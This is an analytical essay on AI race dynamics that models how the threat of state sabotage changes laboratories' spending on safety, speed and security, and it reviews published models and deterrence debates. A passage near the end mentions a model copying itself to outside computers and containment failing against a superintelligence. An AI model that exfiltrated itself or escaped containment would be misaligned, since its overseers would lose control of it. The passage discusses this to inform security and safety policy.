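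The analysis so far also assumes that only the winner's safety matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser's tests add to the danger, each state invests less in safety because it controls a smaller part of the risk. Applying this idea to the even race increases the safety benefit of default wins. If the risk depends equally on both projects' safety whenever both survive, safety is only one half without attacks. It rises to two thirds when q is 0.2, because a project left without a rival bears the full consequences of its own carelessness. This result assumes that attacks come before the removed project has run any dangerous tests.

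The even race also has a single payoff, at the launch. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose profits and dangers continue over time, including a case in which the danger persists after the firms stop advancing. In that case, a general increase in danger prolongs the race. The firms may lose everything even if they stop, so they have little future to protect and additional risk does little to deter them. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

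A lasting threat of sabotage could work in the same way. Suppose a firm earns 1 a year and discounts future income at 5 per cent, so its future income is worth 1/0.05, or 20. A more dangerous product would raise its yearly income to 1.1 but add one percentage point to the yearly risk of ruin. That would lower the value to 1.1/0.06, or 18.3, so the firm declines. If saboteurs also have a 15 per cent chance of destroying the firm each year, the safer product is worth 1/0.20, or 5, and the more dangerous one 1.1/0.21, or 5.2, so the firm takes the risk. The neutral case therefore holds for a single launch, but not for a firm that must survive year after year to collect its reward.

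A default win would end the contest between rivals, and Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a rough idea of how much pressure that contest creates. In Gan's model, three AI laboratories decide how much of their computing power to use for building more capable systems. They always use 5 per cent for safety research, so going faster leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Gan takes several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe when the laboratories race at full speed.

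If a lottery awarded the prize instead, so that speed did not help anyone to win, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, and the dangerous period of development would last 55 months instead of 18. Some risk remains because each laboratory still counts only a third of the danger it creates and prefers earlier rewards. The contest and this undercounting multiply each other's effects. If the contest stayed but each laboratory counted all the danger from its own research, the probability would be 33 per cent. A laboratory would be entirely free of the contest only if it knew that all its rivals were gone, and a small chance of winning by default would bring only a small part of that relief.

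### Whether sabotage makes the winner harder to predict

Removing a rival lets a weaker project win without catching up, but whether sabotage makes a race less predictable depends on which project it hits. If the leader wins with probability p, the variance of the event "the leader wins" is p(1 − p). This is zero when the result is certain and highest, at 0.25, when the two projects are equally likely to win.

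The table starts with a leader that wins 90 per cent of the time and adds a 30 per cent chance of removal. It counts only races that have a winner.

| Target of the attacks | Leader's share of wins | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.09 |
| Either project, independently | 71.5% | 0.20 |
| Leader only | 63% | 0.23 |
| Follower only | 93% | 0.07 |

When both projects face a 30 per cent chance of removal, both survive 49 per cent of the time, and the leader then wins nine times in ten. Each is the sole survivor 21 per cent of the time, and nobody wins the remaining 9 per cent of races. The leader therefore wins 65.1 per cent of all races, or 71.5 per cent of those with a winner. If each project's chance of removal is q, equal exposure multiplies the distance between one half and the leader's share of races with a winner by (1 − q)/(1 + q). Two projects that start level therefore stay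 level, and equal exposure adds no variance. Attacking only one of two level projects makes the result more predictable. With the same 30 per cent chance of removal, the target wins 35 per cent of the time, and the variance of the result falls from 0.25 to 0.23.

The race also becomes predictable again when attacks almost always destroy the leader, because the follower then almost always wins. If the leader starts with a 90 per cent chance of winning, the variance of the outcome is highest when its chance of removal is about 44 per cent.

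A competitor has the most to gain from sabotaging the leading project. Stäbler lists five studies, both theoretical and empirical, in which sabotage is aimed at the most able or best-performing contestant. Sabotage between competitors is therefore likely to make the winner less certain, at least until it becomes so effective that being ahead is a disadvantage.

The variance is a poor guide to safety, however, because the possibility of removal encourages safety in the project that might be left without a rival, whether the result becomes more or less predictable. When only the follower is exposed, the result is more predictable, and the leader can be more careful because it may win by default. When only the leader is exposed, the result is less predictable, and the follower has reason to be more careful. The leader's incentives then change only once the follower adjusts.

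### Noise and the reward for speed

Random setbacks work differently because both projects stay in the race. Suppose that the higher score wins, as in the Armstrong model, but that luck and random damage add normally distributed noise, with standard deviation w, to the difference between the two scores.

A little extra speed changes the winner only in races that would otherwise have ended in almost a tie. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* makes this point precisely: in equilibrium, effort depends on how likely a contestant's luck is to match exactly the best luck among its rivals. If one project is ahead by Δ before the noise, the gain from a little more speed is proportional to

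(1/w) × exp(−Δ² / 2w²),

which is the height of the bell curve at the lead. The next table shows how many percentage points a project adds to its chance of winning by raising its score by 0.01.

| Lead in scores (Δ) | w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

When the projects are level, more noise always reduces the gain from hurrying. When one project is ahead, more noise increases the gain as long as the noise level, w, is smaller than the lead, and reduces it after that. With a lead of 0.5 and very little noise, nobody gains anything from hurrying because the result is already settled, but more noise makes it uncertain again. Kräkel and Sliwka found the same pattern for effort in tournaments. In *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) report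 a related result by Wang that total effort peaks at a higher level of noise when the players are more unequal.

For two equal projects with full enmity, equilibrium safety is about 1.25 × w, up to the limit of 1. If ordinary research luck gives a w of 0.2, safety is 0.25. Suppose sabotage then causes each project random setbacks, with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.15. Independent sources of noise combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so w rises to 0.29 and safety to 0.37.

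Cutting safety hurts a project only if it wins, so each project compares the gain in its chance of winning with the chance it already has. With a lead of 0.3 and a w of 0.1, the follower wins about once in 740 races, so it has almost nothing to lose by cutting safety, and an extra 0.01 in its score improves its chance by about a third. If w doubles, it wins one race in 15, and the same extra speed improves its chance by only a tenth. More noise therefore reduces the pressure on a follower to cut safety at any lead, and can increase it only for the leader.

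In equilibrium, the leader also trades part of its advantage for safety, so the scores are closer together than the capabilities. The table below shows the result for a capability lead of 0.3 at full enmity.

| Noise (w) | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Follower's chance of winning | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 20% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 32% | 68% |
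| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 40% | 46% |

A little noise makes this race more dangerous, mainly because the careless follower now wins one time in five. The leader's safety hardly changes. With more noise, both projects become much more careful, which outweighs the follower's higher chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the same two effects. Decisiveness in their model is roughly the inverse of w. When decisiveness falls, the state that is behind wins more often, which by itself increases risk, but both states gain less by cutting safety, which reduces risk. The second effect is usually larger. In their simulations with known capabilities, risk rises sharply with decisiveness up to a value of about 20 and then declines slightly. That decline matches the first two rows of the table, since a decisiveness of 20 corresponds to a w of about 0.09. In Gan's scenario, where the three laboratories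 are level, halving decisiveness lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent, and doubling it raises the probability to 81 per cent.

The race for the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this certainty made the race more decisive, and that spending on safety fell relative to spending on speed. If they are right, sabotage that made progress uncertain would relieve the most pressure late in a close race. The example is suggestive at best, because the war and the scale of the project also changed in those years.

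Drugov and Ryvkin show that increasing the variance of the noise does not reliably reduce effort. Effort is sure to fall, for any number of equal players and any division of prizes, only if the noise becomes more spread out everywhere, so that no two points in its distribution move closer together. In one of their examples with two players, noise clustered at the extremes has a larger variance than noise clustered around the middle, but both lead to the same effort.

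This matters for rare but devastating attacks. Suppose that two level projects race with a w of 0.1, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of a setback so large that it loses unless its rival suffers one too. If the setback costs one point of score, the standard deviation of the difference more than triples, to 0.32. But in about nine races out of ten the projects are still level, and the gain from speed in those races is as large as before, so on average the gain falls by only about 10 per cent. If the noise were still bell-shaped, with the same standard deviation of 0.32, the gain would fall by more than two thirds. Frequent setbacks of varying size therefore relieve pressure more than an occasional disaster that adds the same variance.

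### Uncertainty in the moratorium model

Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty usually helps. In their model, two states each race or pause, and a pause is attractive in more circumstances when uncertainty, σ, is higher. They describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas some state always wins and σ only affects which one, so it is noise in the contest, much like w.

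Under their formulas, a state would rather pause, even if its rival races, when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds a certain multiple of the value of winning safely. If the two states are level and the winner takes everything, that multiple falls from 8.9 to 2.2 when σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so the prospect of a much less harmful catastrophe would be enough for both to stop racing.

With a capability lead of 0.3, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 again has opposite effects on the two states. For the state behind, the catastrophe cost required for a pause falls from 17.8 to 4.2. When σ is 0.1, the leader pauses whatever the cost of a catastrophe, because its rival can hardly overtake it. When σ is 0.2, it pauses only if that cost is at least 0.15, which is a small change. At a lead of 0.5, the leader pauses whatever the cost at both values of σ. Noise therefore favours a pause mainly through its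 effect on close rivals and on the state behind.

Real doubt about whether superintelligence can be built, by contrast, would shrink the difference between racing and pausing without changing which is better. If nobody can build it, both choices lead to the same result, apart from the money spent. Similarly, attacks that destroy both projects or neither leave safety unchanged. We should therefore not expect sabotage that only makes everyone less likely to succeed to produce the calming effect that Roussel and colleagues find.

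### When the careful project is the easier target

Like a late setback, the surprise removal of the leader also lets a less careful follower launch instead. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that if the higher score wins for certain, the follower's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, the follower is a tenth as safe. The danger is therefore worst between bitter enemies, who also have the strongest motive to attack.

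The danger is smaller if the surviving state can still delay its launch. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state launches an immature technology to avoid losing to its rival. Once its only rival is gone, a state no longer has that reason and could take the time to master the technology first.

Even when two projects are equally fast, the careful one may be more vulnerable to attack. A project that admits inspectors and publishes its safety tests also reveals to attackers where its computers are and how far it has got. Longer testing also gives attackers more time. Suppose a careful project would launch with a safety of 0.8 and a careless one with 0.5, and each wins half of the races in which both survive. Without attacks, the risk is 35 per cent. If each has a 30 per cent chance of removal, the risk falls to 32 per cent, because some races end without a launch. But if the careful project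 has a 50 per cent chance of removal and the careless one 10 per cent, the careless project wins 71 per cent of the races that have a winner, and the risk rises to 39 per cent.

Those safety levels are fixed by assumption, and the even race suggests that projects might not keep them. If the two projects in that race face the same unequal chances of removal and can choose their safety levels again, the sheltered project raises its safety to 0.85 because it expects to win by default about half the time. The exposed project chooses only 0.76. Total risk is 17 per cent, about half of what it was without attacks.

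Sabotage therefore favours unsafe winners only if the hidden project is careless for some other reason. It may not know that its rival is exposed. It may have no outside experts to find its mistakes, or its leaders may not much mind a catastrophe. A government could also hide a project because it intends to skip precautions that inspectors would demand.

Secrecy had different effects in the historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme partly because it feared retaliation, and it put secrecy ahead of speed. It refused international inspections, finished its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without setting off a race with its rivals. Hiding can therefore slow a project down. But secrecy did not make the Soviet biological weapons programme safe. That programme worked in closed cities that most maps left out, and it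 caused the outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

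## Rushing to finish before an attack

In the neutral case, a project's chance of removal is the same whatever the project does. But a saboteur who has two years to find a way in is more likely to succeed than one who has two months. If the danger of attack lasts until launch, a project can reduce that danger by launching sooner, and it may spend less time on testing to do so.

Suppose a project has working technology and could launch today, but nobody has done any safety work on it, so a launch today would certainly end in catastrophe. If the project first spends a time T on safety work, the risk falls to exp(−vT), where v is the rate of safety learning. With v at 1 a year, the risk is 37 per cent after one year and 14 per cent after two.

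Meanwhile a rival may launch first, or saboteurs may destroy the project, and a prize that comes later is worth a little less anyway. Each of these has a yearly rate, and H is their sum:

H = discount rate + rival's arrival rate + sabotage rate.

At full enmity, the project's payoff from waiting for a time T is

exp(−HT) × (1 − exp(−vT)).

The first factor is how much of the prize's value remains on average after the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch is safe. Waiting pays for as long as the second factor grows faster, in percentage terms, than the first one shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives v × exp(−vT) = H × (1 − exp(−vT)), and therefore

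risk per launch = H / (v + H), with a wait of T = (1/v) × ln(1 + v/H).

The table shows the result when v is 1 per year. As in the even race, the numbers are invented and only the directions matter.

| Yearly rate of loss (H) | Wait before launch (years) | Risk per launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.04 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 2.40 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 1.61 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 1.10 | 33% |
| 1.00 | 0.69 | 50% |

If H is 0.25 and saboteurs then add another 0.25, the project cuts its wait from 1.61 to 1.10 years, which raises the risk per launch from 20 to 33 per cent. Hurrying makes sense for the project because its payoff is 0.385, compared with 0.358 if it keeps to its old plan.

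The attacks also prevent some launches, but not enough to offset the added risk from rushing. With a discount rate of 0.05 and a rival's rate of 0.20, the chance that this project launches and causes a catastrophe rises from 14 to 20 per cent.

A small threat of attack raises the risk most for a project that had little reason to hurry before, such as one with no close rival. Adding 0.1 to H raises the risk by about 8 percentage points if H was 0.05, but by only 2 if it was 1.

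The risk depends only on the ratio of H to v. If safety learning and every part of H were ten times slower, the same threat would still raise the risk from 20 to 33 per cent, and the wait before launch would fall from 16 years to 11. Faster learning can cancel out the threat's effect on risk. If v doubles along with H, the project launches after 0.80 years with the risk still at 20 per cent.

Lower enmity weakens the rush but doesn't remove it. At an enmity of one half, with a rival that will launch at a safety of 0.8, the same threat of sabotage raises the risk from 14 to 23 per cent. Less damaging attacks also have a smaller effect. If each attack destroys half of the project's remaining value, H rises by only half the attack rate.

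### When attacks slow the rival too

Sabotage also slows the rival, which leaves the project more time for safety work. Suppose the discount rate is 0.05 and the rival's arrival rate is 0.20, so H is 0.25. If both sides then begin attacking each other, the project faces a sabotage rate of 0.10, but the rival's arrival rate falls to 0.05. H falls to 0.20, so the project waits 1.79 years instead of 1.61, and its risk falls from 20 to 16.7 per cent.

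In general, sabotage makes the launch safer if

sabotage rate < fall in the rival's arrival rate.

In the example, the rival's rate falls by 0.15, so a sabotage rate above 0.15 would have increased the risk. If attacks also disrupt safety work, the risk falls only if H falls by a larger percentage than v. A sabotage rate of 0.10 that also slowed safety learning by a fifth would leave the risk at exactly 20 per cent.

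A project that is far ahead can gain little from attacks on its rival. If the rival's arrival rate is only 0.05, those attacks can reduce H by at most 0.05, so the leader hurries if it is itself attacked at a rate above 0.05. In a close race, the rival's arrival rate is higher, and attacks on the rival can reduce H by more.

As with a secret removal, a setback to the rival does not ease the pressure to rush unless the project knows about it. Conversely, a project that wrongly expects sabotage at a rate of 0.25 cuts its wait as much as one that really faces that rate, but no attack slows its rival.

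Attacks that destroy the rival instead of slowing it have a different effect over time. The threat makes projects hurry at first, and the survivor can slow down only after an attack succeeds. If each project faces removal at a rate of 0.10 and the rival's arrival rate stays at 0.20 while it survives, H is 0.35 while both are racing, and the project would launch at a risk of about 26 per cent. Once it knows that its rival is gone, H falls to 0.15 and the risk to 13 per cent.

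Fear of attack can also make the rival shorten its wait. This raises the rival's arrival rate, which gives the first project another reason to hurry. If the rival's arrival rate is inversely proportional to its wait and both projects face a sabotage rate of 0.25, each waits about 0.94 years, ignoring the chance that one of them is removed. The risk per launch is then 39 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the rival did not react to the threat.

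### If launching does not end the danger

The analysis so far is based on the assumption that saboteurs can't attack a project after it launches. That may be true of a weapon that deters attack, but a data centre is no harder to bomb after a launch than before it.

Suppose the project has to survive for ten years to keep its prize, and the sabotage rate before launch is 0.25. If the rate stays at 0.25 after launch, the project faces ten years of danger no matter when it launches. Hurrying doesn't shorten that time, so the threat doesn't change the wait before launch, as in the neutral case. H includes only the danger that launching would remove. With 0.25 for discounting and the rival, the results are as follows.

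| Sabotage rate after launch | Effective H | Wait before launch (years) | Risk per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 33% |
| 0.125 | 0.375 | 1.30 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.61 | 20% |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.04 | 13% |

In the last row, launching provokes more attacks, so the project waits longer than it would without any sabotage.

The result changes if the technology earns income continuously. A company that earns money from its system every month until somebody destroys it has a reason to launch early, even if launching does nothing to protect the system. If the rate of attack is the same before and after launch, it reduces the value of a delayed launch exactly as discounting does. The full sabotage rate therefore belongs in H, and the company rushes as much as it would if the danger ended at launch.

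If a project can guess when attacks will start, that date works like a deadline, even if no attack takes place. For example, a project that expects no attacks for 1.2 years, and then a sabotage rate of 1 a year, will launch just as the dangerous period begins. With v at 1 and H at 0.25 until then, it launches at a risk of 30 per cent instead of 20.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the two firms also earn profits continuously, Fudenberg and Koh find that a lower discount rate makes a safe pace easier to sustain. A constant chance that attacks destroy both firms at once would act like a higher discount rate and so favour racing. The threat would have this effect only if the danger of catastrophe grows as capability moves further ahead of safety, because an impatient firm gives little weight to the greater danger later. If the danger is the same whenever capability is ahead, the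 discount rate does not affect whether the firms can sustain a safe pace, and neither would the threat of attack.

### One more month of delay

Gan's November 2026 model of three AI laboratories specifies exactly when a laboratory accepts another month of delay. Gan calls the benefit of that month "the value of a month" and measures it as the fall in cumulative hazard. For small risks, cumulative hazard is nearly the same as the probability of catastrophe.

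A laboratory that arrives a month earlier gains the monthly discount rate r, which is 0.25 per cent. It also improves its odds of winning the commercial prize, and in a level race this is worth another 2.5 per cent. But each laboratory counts only one third of the extra hazard it causes, so another month of delay has to reduce the industry's hazard by three times this combined gain before the laboratory accepts it. For N laboratories, the hurdle is

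N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where κ is how strongly the contest rewards a head start and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N at 3, κ at 0.075 a month and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month.

A common rule that set one pace for all three laboratories would reflect the full hazard and give none of them a head start, so its hurdle would be only 0.25 per cent. The laboratories would take 69 months to complete the same stretch of development that takes 18 months when they race, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to 6 per cent.

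Gan's model does not include attacks, but it is easy to add them. Let a be the monthly chance that saboteurs destroy a laboratory before it finishes. The laboratory's payoff shrinks by a factor of exp(−aT), just as discounting shrinks it by exp(−rT), where T is now its arrival date. The sabotage rate therefore adds to the discount rate, and the hurdle becomes

N × (r + a) + κ × (N − 1) × π.

A 1 per cent monthly chance of attack, or about one in six over 18 months, adds 3 points to the hurdle and raises it to about 11.3 per cent. In Gan's calculations, a hurdle of 10.6 per cent is already enough to make laboratories put all the computing power that they do not reserve for safety into research. They then finish in 14.6 months, with an 81 per cent probability of catastrophe. (This extension ignores the chance that attacks remove a rival or a source of danger.)

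The same threat would do more damage to cooperation. If the whole industry loses what the attackers destroy, the hurdle under a common rule rises from 0.25 to 1.25 per cent. Gan's other cases imply that the probability of catastrophe would then be between 12 and 33 per cent, up from 6 per cent without attacks. Even laboratories that trusted each other completely would move faster if they expected a foreign power to strike.

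Sabotage might also make a head start less decisive. If sabotage halved κ, the hurdle would fall by 3.75 points, which would outweigh an attack rate of up to 1.25 per cent a month. This is the same condition as in the waiting model, with a less decisive head start in place of a slower rival.

The 8.3 per cent hurdle comes from a scenario, and nobody has measured it. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, and chooses κ to match. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent. A 1 per cent monthly chance of attack would then add more to the hurdle than the contest and discounting combined.

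In Gan's model, waiting can also be dangerous, because a laboratory may lose control of a system while still developing it. At the racing pace, a month of delay removes 10.8 points of hazard through better safety knowledge but adds 2.6 through longer exposure to this risk. If the laboratories learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

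Requiring laboratories to do more safety work does not remove the pressure to rush either. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if every laboratory had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, but the laboratories would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. In the waiting model, faster safety learning likewise shortens the wait but still reduces the risk.

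### When a larger disaster does not deter

The waiting project may hurry, but it always does some safety work. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the economist David Tan describes a race in which two states may launch even though they expect a loss from doing so. In his model, as in the waiting model, risk falls exponentially as research continues.

Let V be the value of the technology, I the cost of launching it, D the harm that a catastrophe does to each state, and p the chance that a launch is safe. If the winner takes everything, the state that launches expects

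p × V − (1 − p) × D − I,

and the state that doesn't launch expects −(1 − p) × D. The expected harm from a catastrophe is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Launching first is better whenever V > I/p, however large D is.

With p at 0.8, I at 10 and D at 100, a state will launch to forestall its rival if the technology is worth more than 12.5. Without a rival to forestall, it would launch only if the technology were worth at least 37.5. If the technology is worth 25, the state expects to lose 10 by launching, but it launches because it would expect to lose 20 if its rival launched instead. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling D to 200 raises the upper threshold to 62.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range.

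The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one state holds back, its rival launches at once with the same risk. If the rival might also wait, holding back postpones the danger and gives both states time to learn, as in the model of Stafford and colleagues. Tan's result therefore describes the last moment of a race better than the years before it. In the waiting model, that moment corresponds to an arrival rate so high that the wait is almost zero. Tan also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which states choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first.

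Sabotage hurts only its target, so its effect does not cancel out as that of a shared disaster does. If saboteurs destroy the winner's technology after launch with probability q, the lower threshold becomes I / ((1 − q) × p). When q is one half, the threshold is 25 instead of 12.5. The risk of losing the prize therefore deters a launch even where the risk of a shared disaster doesn't. But if saboteurs threaten only a state that has yet to launch, holding back becomes worse and the threshold falls.

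Tan expects monitoring to calm a race early on but destabilise it near the end. A leader that sees its rival is years away has time for safety, but a laggard that sees its rival about to finish may launch an unready system in self-defence. A state also has more reason to launch first if it believes its technology is safer than its rival's. With D at 100, believing that its own launch is 10 percentage points safer lowers the state's threshold from 12.5 to zero. Such a state would expect an attack to leave the launch to someone less careful, so a threat of sabotage would probably make it hurry even more.

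### Racing to superintelligence before an attack

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have used this kind of argument against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr returns to their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that the threat is unlikely to stop AI progress, especially because a state that can reach superintelligence before its rival strikes could then prevent the strike.

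In the waiting model, this is a launch that ends the danger of attack, which is the case where a threat causes the greatest rush. But the argument also depends on a substantial danger of attack, and Mazarr doubts that there is one. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. If leaders share these doubts, they expect a sabotage rate close to zero and have little reason to hurry to finish before an attack.

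*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would fight a preventive war over AI. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. Yet it warns that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Mazarr agrees that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. Defenders of the deterrence proposal reply, in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that states would have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage with or without a formal doctrine. If so, states in the race would have some fear of attack whatever governments announce.

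The other requirement is that finishing ends the danger. That is most plausible if superintelligence arrives suddenly and is immediately overwhelming. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across different fields, with some advances taking years to yield any practical advantage. On that path, no single launch would put a project out of danger, so it would have less reason to rush. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, partly because states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks. If a rival could still retaliate, the winner would be only partly protected.

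Mazarr's two positions are compatible, since he makes the racing argument against people who expect a sudden leap. But his argument is weakest on the gradual path, which he thinks is likely.

A state that rushes might still not finish in time. IAPS thinks that if AI moves from advanced to superintelligent over months or years, China would probably have time to notice an American lead and respond, though an unexpected jump in capability might take it by surprise. Finishing sooner reduces the overall risk of attack if the yearly chance stays the same, but a visible sprint could provoke an attack. A project that cuts its remaining time by a third but doubles the yearly chance of attack faces more danger overall. This may be why *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, contrary to Mazarr, that attacks or the threat of them can keep leading developers from rushing ahead, though it does not regard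 the point as conclusive.

The argument also leaves out that the rival can be sabotaged too. If both countries' projects are vulnerable, each may slow the other, and a project's launch becomes safer when the fall in the rival's arrival rate exceeds the project's own sabotage rate. This seems more plausible when the two countries are nearly level than when one is well ahead. A clear leader gains little from attacks on its rival and has the strongest reason to fear attacks on itself, so Mazarr's worry applies best to a clear leader that expects a sudden breakthrough and a credible attack.

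Mazarr would prefer that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that each disperse, conceal and defend its own in case the promises fail. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend greater resilience as an alternative to an all-out race. In the waiting model, either policy lowers the sabotage rate, but it also lets the rival regain any speed it had lost to sabotage. If sabotage had raised H from 0.25 to 0.50 without slowing the rival, ending it would lower the risk from 33 to 20 per cent. But if sabotage had slowed the rival enough to bring H down to 0.20, ending it would raise the risk from 17 to 20 per cent.

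## Money spent on protection or attack instead of safety

Dispersing, hiding or defending a project takes people, money and time. The waiting model assumed that lowering the sabotage rate required no resources, but a project on a fixed budget has to take them from speed or safety. The same is true of attacks on its rival. The even race can show how much is taken from safety.

### A budget for hardening

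Let each project divide its unit of effort among speed x, safety s and hardening d, the spending that makes it more difficult to sabotage. Saboteurs strike the winner just before its launch, and it survives with probability d^g, where g measures how strongly survival depends on protection. To leave wins by default aside, suppose that nobody launches if the attack succeeds. A project's payoff is then

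d^g × s × x / (x + y).

At the best split, a little more effort adds the same percentage to the payoff wherever it goes. That percentage is proportional to g/d for hardening, to 1/s for safety and, when the projects are alike, to 1/(2x) for speed. Safety is therefore twice as large as speed, as it was before, and hardening is g times as large as safety. The shares add up to 1, so

s = 2 / (3 + 2g).

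| g | Hardening | Speed | Safety | Chance that the winner survives | Risk per launch | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 76% | 38% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 40% | 60% | 24% |

At a g of 0.5, a project spends a quarter of its effort on hardening, and its safety falls from 0.67 to 0.50. Two-thirds of that effort comes from safety and one-third from speed, because the project was spending twice as much on safety as on speed before. Total risk falls, but only because half of the winners never launch. If saboteurs struck both projects independently and a survivor could win by default, safety would be 0.59, still below the original 0.67.

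These large effects depend on the extreme assumption that saboteurs always destroy an unprotected project. If an unprotected project instead has a 60 per cent chance of surviving, and hardening raises that chance to 0.6 + 0.4 × √d, a project spends less than 4 per cent of its effort on hardening and safety falls only to 0.64. Protection takes much away from safety only when the threat is severe and protection works well.

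Safety also depends on who pays for protection. If a government guards both projects at its own expense, nothing a project does changes its chance of survival, so safety stays at 0.67, as in the neutral case.

### Protection that also makes a launch safer

Some protection also improves safety. For example, a control that keeps a spy from copying an AI model may also keep the model from copying itself to outside computers. Suppose each unit of hardening counts as t units of safety, so a launch is safe with probability s + t × d. The results for g = 0.5 are as follows.

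| t | Hardening | Separate safety work | Effective safety | Chance that the winner survives | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 71% | 35% |
| 0.67 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 87% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 | 87% | 35% |
| 0.89 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.67 | 87% | 29% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 87% | 22% |

The overlap between hardening and safety restores none of the lost safety until t passes two-thirds. Each unit of hardening also provides t units of safety, so it takes a net 1 − t units of effort. The project still puts a quarter of its effort into speed, half into effective safety and a quarter into hardening, counted net. As t rises, that last quarter produces more hardening. At a t of 0.5, the project does twice as much hardening as it would without the overlap and half as much separate safety work, because the hardening supplies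 the other half. Its effective safety is unchanged, so the whole benefit of the overlap goes into surviving sabotage.

When t reaches two-thirds, the project has no separate safety work left to cancel. From that point on, it keeps three-quarters of its effort in hardening, and its effective safety is 0.75 × t. This exceeds the original 0.67 only when t is above 0.89, so a pound spent on guards and locks must prevent catastrophe almost as well as a pound spent directly on safety. Total risk rises with t at first, because the winners are no more careful and more of them survive to launch.

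There is some evidence that t is above zero for AI. In March 2026, a cross-industry task force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of AI security. According to the draft, which treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, the defences against such a model "substantially overlap" with those against hostile states. But the draft leaves out measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI. Thiergart, its lead author, told an audience of researchers in *Security* (2025) that containment can gain time but that nothing will hold a superintelligence indefinitely.

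For other kinds of protection, t must be close to zero. A concrete roof protects computers from drones, much as burying an enrichment plant protects its centrifuges, but it doesn't help anyone determine whether the model on those computers is safe to release.

The even race also leaves out theft. A thief who copies an AI model can remove its safety training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the thief would not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage the original developer to be careful. Theft also narrows the lead, which makes the winner less careful in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Protecting against theft therefore has a safety benefit that the table misses, and this benefit is much smaller for protection against bombs or corrupted training runs.

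### What security costs an AI laboratory

The usual scale for AI security comes from a 2024 RAND report. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, level 3 keeps out criminal syndicates and disloyal staff, and level 5 might keep out the best-equipped states when they make a laboratory a top priority. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading laboratories were between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4 and some well below. The laboratories don't publish their security levels.

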